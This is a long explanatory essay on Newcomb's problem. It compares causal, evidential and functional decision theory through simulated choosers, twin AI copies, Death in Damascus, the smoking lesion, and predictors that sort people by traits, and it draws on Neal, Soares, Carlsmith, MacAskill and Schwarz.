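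Another worry is that there may be no real chooser to care about. A predictor that can simulate you and a room might have made up the whole facility, including the money. Neal says this would be a major concern in reality but sets it aside. It doesn't favor either choice, since neither wins anyone anything if there is no money, but it makes the decision less important.

### Three simulations and eight cents

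A predictor that can't copy you exactly, because it doesn't know the exact state of your brain, might run several simulations and go with the majority. Running more than one would be pointless if they all did the same thing, so the predictor can vary them at random to reflect what it doesn't know. Several simulations are then a better guide than one.

Neal works out the case of three simulations. He ignores differences caused by distraction and considers choosers who deliberately randomise, for example by rolling dice that can fall differently in each simulation and in reality. Suppose that each of the four choosers takes one box with probability p. The probability that at least two of the three simulated ones do so is:

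q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The real chooser can then expect $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p). This is largest when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, so p is about 0.99983. The expected payoff is then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if everyone always took one box.

The eight cents come from taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. If d is the chance of doing so, the real chooser gains an extra $1,000 × d on average. The million is lost only if at least two of the three simulations also take both boxes. The probability of that is about 3d², so the expected loss is about $3,000,000 × d². At d = 1/6,000, the gain is about 16.7 cents and the loss about 8.3 cents. With a single simulation, the million is lost whenever that simulation takes both boxes. The expected loss is then $1,000,000 × d, a thousand times the gain, so randomising never pays.

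The same probability looks right from the inside. You have one chance in four of being real, in which case taking one box costs you $1,000. You have three chances in four of being simulated, but your choice then matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). You are indifferent between one box and two when:

¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 = ¼ × $1,000

This again gives p(1 − p) = 1/6,000. The probability is stable because you would want to take one box if you thought everyone was taking both more often than that, and both boxes if you thought they were doing so less often. The two theories agree here because your evidence about the other choosers comes from the probability you settle on, not from how your dice fall.

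Neal argues from the eight cents that we shouldn't think of the four choosers as one person who necessarily makes one choice. Some arguments for one-boxing do treat the real and simulated choosers this way, and Aaronson comes close to it in the 2005 post when he compares you and your double to Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens. If the choosers had to act alike, the real one could get only $1,000,000 or $1,000. Randomising can do better only because the real chooser sometimes takes both boxes when most of the simulated ones have taken one.

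A commenter on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, who refers to the 2006 paper as his own, made the same point without dice. You can treat the real and simulated choosers as two people who make two decisions, neither knowing which of the two they are. Less drastic ignorance of this kind is common. Someone may know they descend from a famous person but not whether they are a grandchild or a great-grandchild, and this causes no trouble for causal decision theory.

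The three-simulation case shows that choosers with the same mind can act differently, but it is less damaging to the view that they share a decision procedure. All four choosers use the same p, and the best p is the one you would pick if you were choosing one procedure for all of them. A functional decision theorist can say that the procedure's output is "take one box with probability 0.99983" and gain the eight cents too.

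### When the simulation is perfect

*Newcomb's Paradox*, from the Constructor Theory research programme in the foundations of physics, uses the idea that Neal rejects. The chooser is an automaton that wants as many puppies as possible and can open either box A alone or both A and B. Box B always contains one puppy. Box A contains three if the predictor foresaw that the automaton would open only A, and one otherwise. In this scenario, the laws of nature are deterministic, and the predictor knows them and the automaton's initial state perfectly. The automaton will so get three puppies if it opens only A and two if it opens both.

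The predictor finds out what the automaton will do by simulating it. A perfect simulation has the same algorithm and the same information as the original, so the two reason identically and neither can know which it is. The simulated automaton must consider that the boxes may still be empty, in which case its own choice will decide how the predictor fills them. It therefore opens only box A, and so does the real automaton.

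Unlike this argument, Neal's causal calculation needs a probability of being the simulation, and that probability matters more with puppies. If the real automaton opens one box, it gets one fewer puppy. If the simulated automaton opens one box, the real one gets two more. If s is the probability of being the simulation, one-boxing is better when 2s > 1 − s, or when s is more than one third. A probability of one half is enough, but by a much smaller margin than with a million dollars.

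The puppy argument relies heavily on the premise that both automata must do the same thing. Without it, an automaton that believed it was probably the real one could reason that it would get an extra puppy by opening both boxes. With a perfect simulation and deterministic laws, the premise is true by stipulation, and the three-simulation case can't refute it because the choosers don't differ. Neal wonders, in discussing another problem, whether a simulation that exact would be a separate conscious being. But he doubts that anyone could make such a simulation of a human being, and without one the premise holds only approximately.

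The puppy argument also applies to people with free will, which Constructor Theory takes to be the capacity to create new knowledge when making a choice. Such a person can be predicted even though nobody can know what knowledge a person will create before they create it, because the simulation is a person too and creates the knowledge first. The predictor can't foresee what the simulation will choose and has to run it to find out. Aaronson considers it no more mysterious how your will could influence the predictor's simulation than how it could influence your own brain.

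If the automaton measures a suitably prepared particle and lets the result decide which boxes to open, quantum mechanics prevents any simulation from predicting the choice perfectly. A perfect simulation of the automaton's reasoning would reproduce its decision to measure the particle, but the real and simulated automata could still get different results.

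## A predictor that knows your decision procedure but not the rest of you

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues against causal decision theory with a case that involves two identical minds and no predictor. In it, you are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy of you, moves it far away, and gives you both the same inputs: a room with a whiteboard, markers and two buttons. One button sends $1,000,000 to the other copy, and the other gives you $1,000. This is Lewis's prisoner's dilemma in which the other prisoner is your copy.

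Causal decision theory recommends taking the thousand, because your choice has no effect on the copy's. If you are 99% sure that the copy will take its thousand, the causal calculation gives an expected value of $11,000 for taking yours and $10,000 for sending the million. Carlsmith objects that you should not expect $10,000 if you send the million. Unless something malfunctions, you and the copy will press the same button, so you will get $1,000,000 if you send and $1,000 if you take.

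Everything else you do will match too. If you write a word on your whiteboard, the same word appears on the copy's. Even if someone offered you $10,000,000 to make the boards differ, you would fail, because the copy would think of any trick you thought of. Carlsmith concludes that you control what the copy does, even though you don't cause it.

His argument doesn't require the twins to be perfect copies. If you had a blue hat and your copy had a red one, or if the copying introduced a few small errors, the two of you might write different words. You would very probably still press the same button, because hats have little to do with that choice.

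Soares imagines a predictor called Omicron, Omega's little sister, who models only the part of you that matters to the choice. She can't work out what you would draw, but she can easily work out how many boxes you will take. Aaronson's argument rules her out only if you might let the drawing, or an old friend's name, decide how many boxes you take. She can predict people who choose only by the payoffs.

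### Sharing one calculation

Real people can share a decision procedure without sharing much else. Soares's example is a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. They can catch the stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose half a stag is worth $10 and a hare is worth $4. Hunting the stag is then better if you think the other hunter is more than 40% likely to do the same.

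Soares asks Carlsmith to imagine the two of them playing a game that turns out, after some simple arithmetic, to be a stag hunt. Both notice this, compare the payoffs, reason a little about the other player, and reach the same conclusion. In Soares's view, this shared calculation controls what both of them do, and neither player controls the other.

Now suppose Soares and Carlsmith each have to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, and they get a bonus if the two pictures have the same content. Soares expects the pictures to differ even if they both aim for something obvious, because what Carlsmith draws depends on many details of Carlsmith that Soares lacks. So two people can be effectively copies of each other for one choice but not for another.

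### Setting the output of a procedure

Functional decision theory (FDT) treats Newcomb's problem like the stag hunt. Someone who follows it asks which output of their own decision procedure would have the best results. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write the expected value of an act a in essentially this form:

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(F = a)) × u(a, s)

Here F is the output of your decision procedure, given what you believe. The sum runs over the possible states of the world, s, and u(a, s) is how much you value doing a in state s. The "do" operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets F to a, changes whatever depends on F, and leaves everything else as it was. You then choose the act with the highest value.

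Soares and Levinstein sum up their rule as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." Causal decision theory uses the same formula, except that you set the act itself, so only the effects of the act change. Evidential decision theory uses P(s | a), the ordinary probability of s given that you do a.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, such as F, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. In their example, two calculators would both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 even if humans had built one and aliens on the far side of the universe had built the other, with no common cause to explain the agreement. But if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other in this way, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one.

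This kind of dependence includes ordinary causation. If someone copies down what the calculator shows, what they write depends on the sum and is also caused by the display.

In Newcomb's problem, both your act and the prediction depend on F. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the calculation goes like this:

1. Set F to "one box". You take one box, and the probability that the predictor filled it becomes 0.99. This is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
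2. Set F to "two boxes". You take both, and the probability of a full box becomes 0.01. This is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

FDT therefore recommends one-boxing. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a follower of FDT who knows they are going to one-box, and so is 99% sure of the million, still shouldn't change their mind at the last moment and take the thousand as well. To imagine taking both boxes, the follower has to imagine the procedure giving a different output, and the predictor would then probably have left out the million.

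The remaining 1% may look like room for a compromise, but Soares argues that the theories can't really be disagreeing about it. He calls this a theorem, though he has only jotted down what looks to him like a proof. Say that Omicron reads your procedure correctly 98% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, which makes her right 99% of the time overall. When she tosses the coin, everyone agrees that two-boxing is better by $1,000. When she reads you correctly, you can get only $1,000,000 or $1,000. Combining the cases gives:

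- one-boxing: 0.98 × $1,000,000 + 0.02 × $500,000 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.98 × $1,000 + 0.02 × $501,000 = $11,000

A causal theorist who accepts this way of dividing the problem must defend two-boxing even assuming that Omicron has read them correctly. Most would be willing to, since they think they can't influence the box's contents either way. But they can't defend it by pointing out that real predictors make mistakes.

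Evidential decision theory gives the same two numbers as FDT in Newcomb's problem. The theories give different answers when, as in Nozick's gene case, an act is a sign of something that doesn't depend on the procedure. In the usual example, a lesion makes people love smoking and nearly always gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Under the standard evidential theory, you shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. Under FDT, you should smoke if you enjoy it, because the output of your procedure doesn't affect whether you have the lesion.

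### A coin for a dollar

Soares and Levinstein use a case from the philosopher Ahmed to argue that causal decision theory overlooks something about predictors. Death tells you he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free, and you will die only if you and Death are in the same city. Yesterday he predicted where you would be, and he must stick to his prediction. Death is always right about where you decide to go, but he can't foresee the toss of a truly random coin. A stranger offers to sell you such a coin for $1.

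Suppose you value your life at $1,000. Buying the coin for $1 raises your chance of living from zero to one half, so the purchase is worth ½ × $1,000 − $1 = $499.

Causal decision theory nevertheless recommends keeping the dollar. Your act doesn't change where Death goes, so the theory holds the probability of Death being in each city fixed. The city where Death is less likely to be then seems to offer at least an even chance of survival, worth at least $500, and the coin offers no more than that. FDT assigns no value to choosing either city without the coin, because Death will have predicted whatever your procedure outputs. Like evidential decision theory, it therefore recommends buying the coin.

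This case is more awkward for the causal theory than Newcomb's problem, because nobody can say that Death is rewarding irrational people. The chooser refuses to pay a dollar for an even chance of living, knowing that the alternative is certain death. Soares and Levinstein allow that some other version of causal decision theory might recommend the coin, but they think the case shows that the version they discuss leaves out a real connection between the chooser and the predictor.

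The theory took more than a decade to reach this form. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Drescher (2006) and Dai (2009) among those who had explored similar ideas. Yudkowsky (2010) called his own version "timeless decision theory" and argued for it using binding promises. Before the predictor examines them, a causal theorist would promise to take one box, since this makes the million more likely, but they would refuse to promise not to smoke, since this has no effect on the lesion. So a causal theorist, too, has to admit that predictors differ from lesions. Yudkowsky and Soares set out FDT in 2017, and Levinstein and Soares presented it to academic philosophers in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020).

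### One-boxing when you know you are real

Omicron's model of you could be a few lines of reasoning on a sheet of paper. Such a model doesn't draw pictures or feel the wind, so if you are doing either, you can be sure you are the real chooser. Neal's argument for one-boxing then fails, and a follower of causal decision theory should take both boxes.

FDT still recommends taking one box, because the calculation above doesn't use the probability of being simulated. It requires only that Omicron's forecast dep

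end on your decision procedure. You don't have to wonder which of two beings you are, or care about anyone else's winnings, since the person doing the reasoning is the one who gets the money.

The predictor doesn't have to run the procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has an accurate representation of the chooser's decision function but does not literally implement it. So FDT doesn't need Soares's stronger claim that reasoning accurately about a procedure is a way of instantiating it. The forecast that your friend will tip in whole dollars depends on her rule, whether or not forecasting counts as running it. If her rule weren't to round up, anyone who understood it would have forecast something else.

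A rough model of your procedure is harder to handle than an exact one. Soares and Levinstein think that a decent but imperfect approximation should still vary with your procedure, but they admit that they have no theory of how similar two procedures must be for this to hold. The formula also assumes that you already know what depends on what. Pearl showed how to infer causes from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for the wider kind of dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. It is unclear whether a shrewd acquaintance's hunch about you depends on your procedure in this sense, though the answer is obvious for a calculator or an exact copy.

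### Who controls the prediction?

Soares and Carlsmith both favour one-boxing, but they disagree about whether you control what the predictor does. Soares thinks the box is full because his decision algorithm takes one box, but he doesn't think that he, as a whole person, controls the past.

Soares explains this with two calculators. You use one to check whether 7 divides 1331, and you bet on the answer. Later he uses the other to check whether 1331 is prime, which includes checking whether 7 divides it. (7 doesn't divide 1331, but 1331 isn't prime because it is 11 × 11 × 11.) It would be odd to say that his longer calculation caused your bet, although you both relied on the same arithmetic. Soares regards himself as a longer calculation that contains the one Omicron looked at.

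Carlsmith identifies with his full self. If his decision algorithm were also running in a squid-like person ten light years away, he would feel as though he were controlling something else from a great distance. He asks Soares whether you control your algorithm's output. Soares answers that the algorithm instead controls what he does. However hard he tried, he could not make two-boxing the better option or make his algorithm choose the worse one.

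Carlsmith finds Soares's way of talking coherent and suspects that the rest of the dispute is about words. He seems right about the choice, since both would leave the thousand behind. But the dispute does affect the claim that you might be the simulation. Soares guesses that if a predictor copies your whole mind and gives the copy the same experiences, "you" refers to both, and there is no further fact about which one you are. Neal treats which one you are as a real question and gives each answer a probability of one half. If the predictor has only your decision procedure, neither Soares nor Carlsmith would say that you might be what is inside it. Soares would see it as a fragment of himself that many other people share, and Carlsmith would see it as something separate from himself that he controls.

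Soares grants that someone still wavering between the theories has a messy procedure, sensitive to their personality and to whatever arguments they have just heard. Much more of the person then takes part in the choice, and Soares wouldn't quibble if you said that the person, rather than the algorithm, determines the result.

### Which algorithm is it?

FDT assumes that there is a fact about whether the predictor's procedure is the same as yours. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there may be no such fact. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign whenever ours would not and omits it whenever ours would show one. If the sign has its usual meaning in that country, the calculator computes the negative of each sum, but if people there use it to mark positive numbers, it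 computes the same sums as ours in a different notation. MacAskill holds that the two calculators are just physical processes, and that which algorithm each one runs depends on how we interpret its inputs and outputs.

If he is right, you should take one box under one interpretation of how the predictor works and two boxes under another, and no fact determines which interpretation is correct. A looser standard produces too many matches. On many accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once, because we can map its states onto the steps of a computation in many ways. Some part of the US economy might then match your decision procedure, and you would have to imagine a different economy to imagine choosing differently. MacAskill also objects that a tiny change in a predictor could reverse FDT's advice, and that the theory can recommend taking a box that you know contains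 a bomb.

In 2026 a decision theorist sympathetic to FDT proposed a "pragmatic" version that requires only that you can construct a translation between the inputs and outputs of one process and those of the other, without defining when two algorithms are the same. For the two calculators, the translation leaves the inputs alone and adds or removes a minus sign in the output. The outputs then agree, whatever the foreign manufacturer meant by the sign.

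This is a good answer to the calculator example. Suppose Omicron writes "2" in her notebook whenever her model of you takes one box, and her assistant fills the opaque box whenever a "2" appears there. Whether you interpret her model as running your procedure or its reverse makes no difference to your decision. The choice of symbols is arbitrary, but the assistant's response to them is fixed, so a procedure that takes one box leads to a full box on either interpretation.

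With enough ingenuity, you can match the record of almost any complicated process, such as the US economy, to almost any computation after the fact. The pragmatic version requires a match you can use beforehand, which means understanding how a change in your choice would show up in the other process and affect what you care about. Nobody has offered such a match between a person's mind and the economy, or a reason to think one exists.

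People already have ways of judging whether two processes compute the same function. Programmers accept that two sorting programs do the same job even if they work differently inside. If you can't see inside a process, you can give both processes many different inputs and look for one where their outputs differ. Testing a claimed predictor may also require randomised trials, to find out whether its predictions track people's decisions or some trait that usually goes with them.

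The pragmatic version then uses these judgements in a series of steps:

1. Work out which act causal decision theory recommends and what it is worth.
2. Look for processes in the world that probably match your decision procedure.
3. For each one, find your best choice on the assumption that the other process will choose correspondingly, and allow for the probability that the match isn't real.
4. Depart from the causal recommendation only if doing so is worth more.

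Doubt about whether Omicron's forecast matches your procedure matters little in Newcomb's problem. Let q be the probability that it does. If the forecast matches, one-boxing is better by $999,000, and if it doesn't, one-boxing costs $1,000. One-boxing has the higher expected value when q × 999,000 > (1 − q) × 1,000, or q > 0.001. A causal theorist would need almost the same probability of being a simulation to be persuaded to one-box, because the possible gain and loss are nearly the same in both cases. A predictor with a good record and some insight into how people reason should easily exceed this threshold.

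These steps may not satisfy MacAskill, who distinguishes a standard of right choice from a method for making choices. In chess, checkmate decides who has won, but players rely on rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. The pragmatic version is closer to a method. Its author accepts that two people facing the same Omicron may rightly choose differently because only one of them discovers the match. That seems tolerable, since causal decision theory also gives different advice to people with different beliefs about what causes what, and few philosophers count this against it. But the pragmatic version doesn't try to supply the deeper fact about algorithms that MacAskill finds missing. It shows instead that a chooser can often manage without that fact.

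### Supposing that a sum comes out differently

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later explained his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He focuses on what FDT requires you to imagine. If your procedure outputs "one box" for Newcomb's problem, that is a mathematical fact, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336. To evaluate two-boxing, you have to suppose the mathematical falsehood that your procedure outputs "two boxes".

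Mathematicians make false suppositions when they prove something by contradiction, and they accept whatever follows. But everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work in the same way, and your procedure actually outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "two boxes" implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it holds a million dollars. Schwarz adds that the probabilities may stop making sense, because you presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic while you suppose the different output, and basic arithmetic implies that the output isn't different. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, reports that he goes further and argues that nobody could ever make suppositions like these precise. The reply leaves this point to others.

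Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the lack of a satisfactory account is their theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably contradictory. And a follower of FDT only needs to work out how a certain prediction would differ if the procedure had a different output. This fairly describes what people manage to do, but it doesn't explain how they do it or give the formula a precise meaning.

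Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition, that you are the kind of agent who takes two boxes. This is consistent, since such agents exist. It works well for a predictor that has examined you, because the predictor would have found a two-boxer and left the box empty. It works less well for a counterpart that never had contact with you, such as aliens who independently arrived at your decision procedure, because your being a different kind of agent would not change what they do. To keep the match, you have to suppose something about the procedure you share with them, which means making the impossible supposition again. The pragmatic version avoids this by taking the match as given. You consider each rule you could follow, use the translation to work out what the matching process would do, and compare the results, without asking what else would be true if mathematics were different.

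Schwarz also doubts we need a new theory to get cooperation between twins. In his version, two prisoners each serve one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years. Suppose each cares about the other's sentence as much as their own, and so wants a low total. If the other prisoner is silent, staying silent makes the total two years rather than ten. If the other confesses, the total is ten years either way. Silence is never worse, so causal decision theory can recommend it. Such concern for others may well be why people often cooperate in real life, but Schwarz's argument doesn't answer Carlsmith, who stipulates that neither copy cares about the other. Schwarz admits that a causal decision theorist who cares about others would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which he thinks is the rational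 choice.

His most original case involves a shared procedure but no predictor. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know having them would make you miserable. You also have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against children, you might not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having children, even though you know you exist.

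Suppose your existence is worth 100 to you and having children would reduce that value by 30. Let q be the probability that your father's decision depended on the same procedure as yours, and assume that otherwise he would have had you anyway. Having children is worth 70. Not having them is worth (1 − q) × 100, because with probability q you would never have been born. FDT therefore recommends having children whenever q is above 0.3. Someone who followed causal decision theory would have none and get the full 100.

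Schwarz concludes that followers of FDT have a much worse life in this case than followers of causal decision theory. His comparison changes the theory that the child follows but not the one that the father followed. If both followed causal decision theory, the father would have had no children, and the child would not exist to get the 100. The result in the twin case also depends on which theory the other person follows. A causal theorist paired with a follower of FDT who mistakes them for a twin does best, with $1,001,000, but two causal theorists get only $1,000 each.

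## A predictor that only sorts people into groups

Some predictors contain nothing that resembles your decision procedure. Suppose the predictor notes your birthplace, your height and whether you have taken a philosophy course, looks up how people with the same answers chose in the past, and fills the opaque box accordingly. It doesn't simulate anyone, so you can't be the simulation. Neal says that building such a predictor would take plenty of money and few scruples, and argues that anyone who faced it should take both boxes.

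### How the predictor learns what people choose

Neal's example uses four yes-or-no facts: whether someone was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall, and has a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. Together these sort people into 16 groups. A fact can help predict a choice even if it has no effect on anyone's reasoning. Height probably has little influence on how people choose, but shorter people are more likely to be women, and women may choose differently from men.

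The predictor needs to know what share of each category takes one box. It can't find out with a questionnaire, because people often act differently when the money is real. Instead, it has to deceive a sample of people by telling them that they face a predictor with an accuracy of, say, 0.7, and perhaps by bribing others to vouch for this. It then records what the sample does. If the results allow an accuracy of 0.7, the claim is true for later participants. If they don't, the predictor tries a lower figure on a new sample. In principle, the figure could keep falling to 0.5, but Neal sees little reason to expect people to become less predictable as the claimed accuracy falls.

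Predicting the more common choice in each category usually makes the predictor more accurate for one kind of chooser than the other. Suppose 800 people in 1,000 belong to category A, where 5% take one box, and 200 belong to category B, where 55% do. A predictor that expects two-boxing from everyone in A and one-boxing from everyone in B correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). It can equalize these rates by predicting one-boxing for a random 13.9% of category A, so that it correctly predicts 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers. In another of Neal's examples, only one person in ten belongs to a category where anyone takes one box, and 40% of that category do. The predictor can correctly predict 94% of both one-boxers and two-boxers, but only by predicting one-boxing for nearly everyone in the small category, most of whom take both boxes.

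These shares are invented. The nearest thing to real data comes from an experiment that the psychologists Shafir and Tversky published in 1992, which Neal examines. They told 40 people that a program from MIT had predicted their choice from their answers to several dozen earlier questions. They also said that 92% of those who took one box had found the large prize, against 17% of those who took both. Of the 40 people, 65% took one box. The program didn't exist, but the experimenters found afterwards that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. These figures are probably too high, since they chose the rule to fit the same 40 people. The stakes were also only about a dollar. But evidential and causal decision theory already disagree at an accuracy of 0.5005, so the rule could be much less accurate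 and the two theories would still disagree.

### What you can believe about your own box

If you can work out an accurate predictor's forecast before you choose, you aren't facing Newcomb's problem. Neal illustrates this with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, who favour one-boxing. The predictor asks a graduate student only whether she studies philosophy. She takes both boxes while her classmates nod, and finds the opaque one empty. The story is meant to make two-boxers look foolish, but the student had just heard her classmates scoff at someone who took one box, so she could have guessed that the opaque box was empty. Taking both was therefore the sensible choice under either theory.

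You might not know your category if the predictor uses brain volume or gene variants. In that case, your choice is as informative as the predictor's record suggests, and you should expect the predictor to be right with probability R whichever choice you make.

You might instead know your category but have no idea how its members choose. Your own choice is then a sample of one, which is slight evidence of how the others choose. Neal calculates the probability you should give to the prediction being right if there are two categories and the overall accuracy is 0.7. If the categories are equally large, that probability is also 0.7. If one contains 80% of people, it is 0.717 for members of the larger category and 0.631 for members of the smaller one.

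You also know many things about yourself that the predictor doesn't, such as whether you have read Nozick or have just developed a headache. In one of Neal's examples, someone with a trait that only one participant in five shares should lower the figure from 0.7 to 0.562, which is still high enough for evidential decision theory to recommend one box. In his most lopsided example, the prediction is right with probability 0.769 if you take one box and only 0.287 if you take both. One-boxing still has the higher expected value, at $769,000 compared with $714,000 for two-boxing.

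So the two theories can disagree even when you know a fair amount about the predictor. Neal admits that real participants might not trust the advertised accuracy in their own case, because of their private knowledge. He thinks it is enough that we can easily imagine people who would trust it.

### The Norwegians and the Italians

Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The Norwegians are mostly Protestant and have all read *Peer Gynt*, and the Italians are mostly Catholic and have all read *The Divine Comedy*. The predictor is right with probability 0.8, but you don't know how it makes its predictions. It might use church membership lists, library records, bowling scores or what people order in restaurants.

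To see how this could work, suppose that the two groups are equally large, that 80% of the Norwegians and 20% of the Italians take one box, and that the predictor goes by ancestry alone. It fills the box for every Norwegian and for no Italian. Among 1,000 townspeople, the results are:

| | Number of people | Each receives |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegians who take one box | 400 | $1,000,000 |
| Norwegians who take both | 100 | $1,001,000 |
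| Italians who take one box | 100 | $0 |
| Italians who take both | 400 | $1,000 |

One-boxers receive $800,000 on average and two-boxers $201,000, exactly the expected payoffs under evidential decision theory at this accuracy. But within each group, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers do better overall only because most of them are Norwegian. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

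If you knew all this, you would take both boxes whatever your ancestry. But suppose you know only that you are Norwegian and that one group mostly takes one box, with even odds on which group it is. If you take one box, your probability that the Norwegians are the one-boxers becomes:

(½ × 0.8) / (½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2) = 0.8

Your choice is therefore good evidence that your box is full, though it did nothing to fill it.

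Neal argues that you should take both boxes. He reasons that you would want both once you understood how your choice is connected to the prediction, whatever the connection is, so you should want both before you understand it. He thinks people miss this because the possible connections are so numerous and obscure. If the predictor fully simulates you, the same causal reasoning leads him to recommend taking one box, because your choice may then be what causes the box to be filled.

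### One prediction for everyone

Neal also describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. The participants might be Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the last week. If most people in this population would take one box, the predictor puts a million dollars in everyone's opaque box. Otherwise it leaves all the opaque boxes empty. You know that 80% of the population would make the same choice, but not which choice.

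If you consider yourself a typical soup buyer, the calculation is the same as for the Norwegian. Taking one box makes it 80% likely that the boxes are full, and taking both makes it 80% likely that they are empty, so evidential decision theory recommends taking one. But if anyone gets the million, everyone does, and the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers, so the usual objection that two-boxers end up poorer doesn't apply here.

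An evidential theorist could ask this again by comparing many populations. One-boxers would mostly come from populations with full boxes, just as they mostly come from the Norwegian half of the town, so they would be richer on average. Neal answers a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma by saying that you can't control which group you belong to. That is true, but evidential theorists think the comparison matters even without such control.

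Neal tries to persuade them with the smoking lesion, a case where nearly everyone agrees that you should smoke. Many evidential theorists reach this conclusion because the lesion works through a craving. You learn the bad news from the craving, and you learn nothing more by lighting a cigarette. Neal therefore changes the case so that everyone craves cigarettes equally and knows they are harmless, and the lesion affects which decision theory people find convincing. You now learn the bad news only by deciding to smoke. Neal would still smoke, but he admits that an evidential theorist might not. People agreed about a case in which the craving reveals the lesion, so their agreement may not extend to this one.

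### Pollock's gene

The philosopher John Pollock argued for two-boxing with a story about a genetic test, which Neal discusses. You discover that the predictor bases its prediction on a gene with two variants, one common among one-boxers and the other among two-boxers. After the predictor has filled the boxes, you happen to get the chance to find out which variant you have. From the result you can infer what is in the opaque box, and nearly everyone agrees that you should then take both boxes. Since you would take both whatever the result, Pollock concludes that you should take both without the test, and that paying $500 for it would be a waste.

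Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, replies that you face a different problem before the test than after it. Before the test, your choice is a sign of which variant you have. Afterwards you already know the variant, so your choice is no longer a sign of anything. The theory can therefore recommend one box before the test and two after it without contradiction. Ahmed says that Pollock assumes such signs don't matter, which is the point in dispute.

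Neal sides with Pollock. He thinks an evidential theorist in the altered lesion case would pay to find out whether they had the lesion and then smoke regardless, which he finds clearly irrational. The usual evidential calculation seems to give a stranger result. Suppose that the predictor's accuracy is 0.8, the variants are equally common, and wanting the test is not a sign of either. Taking one box without the test is worth $800,000. If you take the test, you will end up taking both boxes, which is worth:

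½ × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

So an evidential theorist should turn down the test even if it's free, and be willing to pay up to $299,000 to avoid seeing the result. Ahmed's reply shows that this is consistent, but it is still an odd way to treat information about a box that is already full or empty. The evidential theorist can answer that people who turn down the test and take one box leave with more on average.

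Pollock gives $501,000 as the average winnings of a rational, informed chooser, and uses this figure to argue that two-boxers won't necessarily end up poor. Neal objects that this changes the problem, because in Newcomb's problem someone who takes both boxes should expect the opaque one to be empty.

### From birthplace to a model of your reasoning

Functional decision theory (FDT) treats Pollock's gene like the smoking lesion, because the output of your decision procedure doesn't affect your genes. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that most predictors don't rely on that output either. The predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or it might know how you have acted before. It might also paint the transparent box your favourite colour so that you struggle to leave it behind. None of these methods involves running your procedure,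 so FDT would seem to recommend two-boxing in most versions of the problem it was supposed to solve.

The table shows how the theories' advice changes as the predictor's method gets closer to your reasoning. Its entries apply when the predictor is accurate enough for evidential decision theory (EDT) to recommend one box and you can't work out the prediction beforehand.

| What the predictor uses | Causal theory | EDT | FDT |
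|---|---|---|---|
| Your birthplace | Both boxes | One box | Usually both |
| Your personality and past choices | Both boxes | One box | Unclear |
| A model of your decision procedure | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| A conscious simulation of you | One box, if a simulated you would care about the real one | One box | One box |

EDT's advice depends on what you know, not on the predictor's method. If you recognise the personality trait that the predictor uses and know which prediction follows from it, EDT recommends taking both boxes, as it does after the genetic test.

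Even when the predictor knows only your birthplace, FDT may sometimes recommend one box. The predictor's statistics record other people's choices, and some of those people may share your decision procedure. Suppose that more than 30% of Norwegians share it, and that all of those who do take one box. If the procedure chose two boxes instead, the share of Norwegian one-boxers would drop from 80% to below 50%, and the predictor would leave every Norwegian's box empty. A Norwegian who follows FDT should therefore take one box.

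Personality is harder to classify. A predictor like the imaginary MIT program would base its prediction on your choices in other problems. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks whether those earlier choices stay fixed when you suppose that your procedure gives a different output in this problem. If they do, the prediction stays fixed too and you should take both boxes; otherwise, one-boxing may be better. FDT has no rule for deciding this, so its advice is undefined for many predictors that people might actually meet.

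MacAskill objects that FDT's advice must change abruptly somewhere between a case where a physical process puts money in the opaque box and a case where an agent does. In his first case, a physical condition makes people one-boxers and also causes money to appear in their opaque boxes. FDT recommends taking both boxes. In the second, an agent checks for the condition and puts in the money. He presumes that a follower of FDT would switch to one box, and asks why it should matter that the money now arrives through an agent, who may barely understand the task. But a follower of FDT doesn't have to switch, because an agent who only checks for the condition is no more sensitive to your decision procedure than the condition is.

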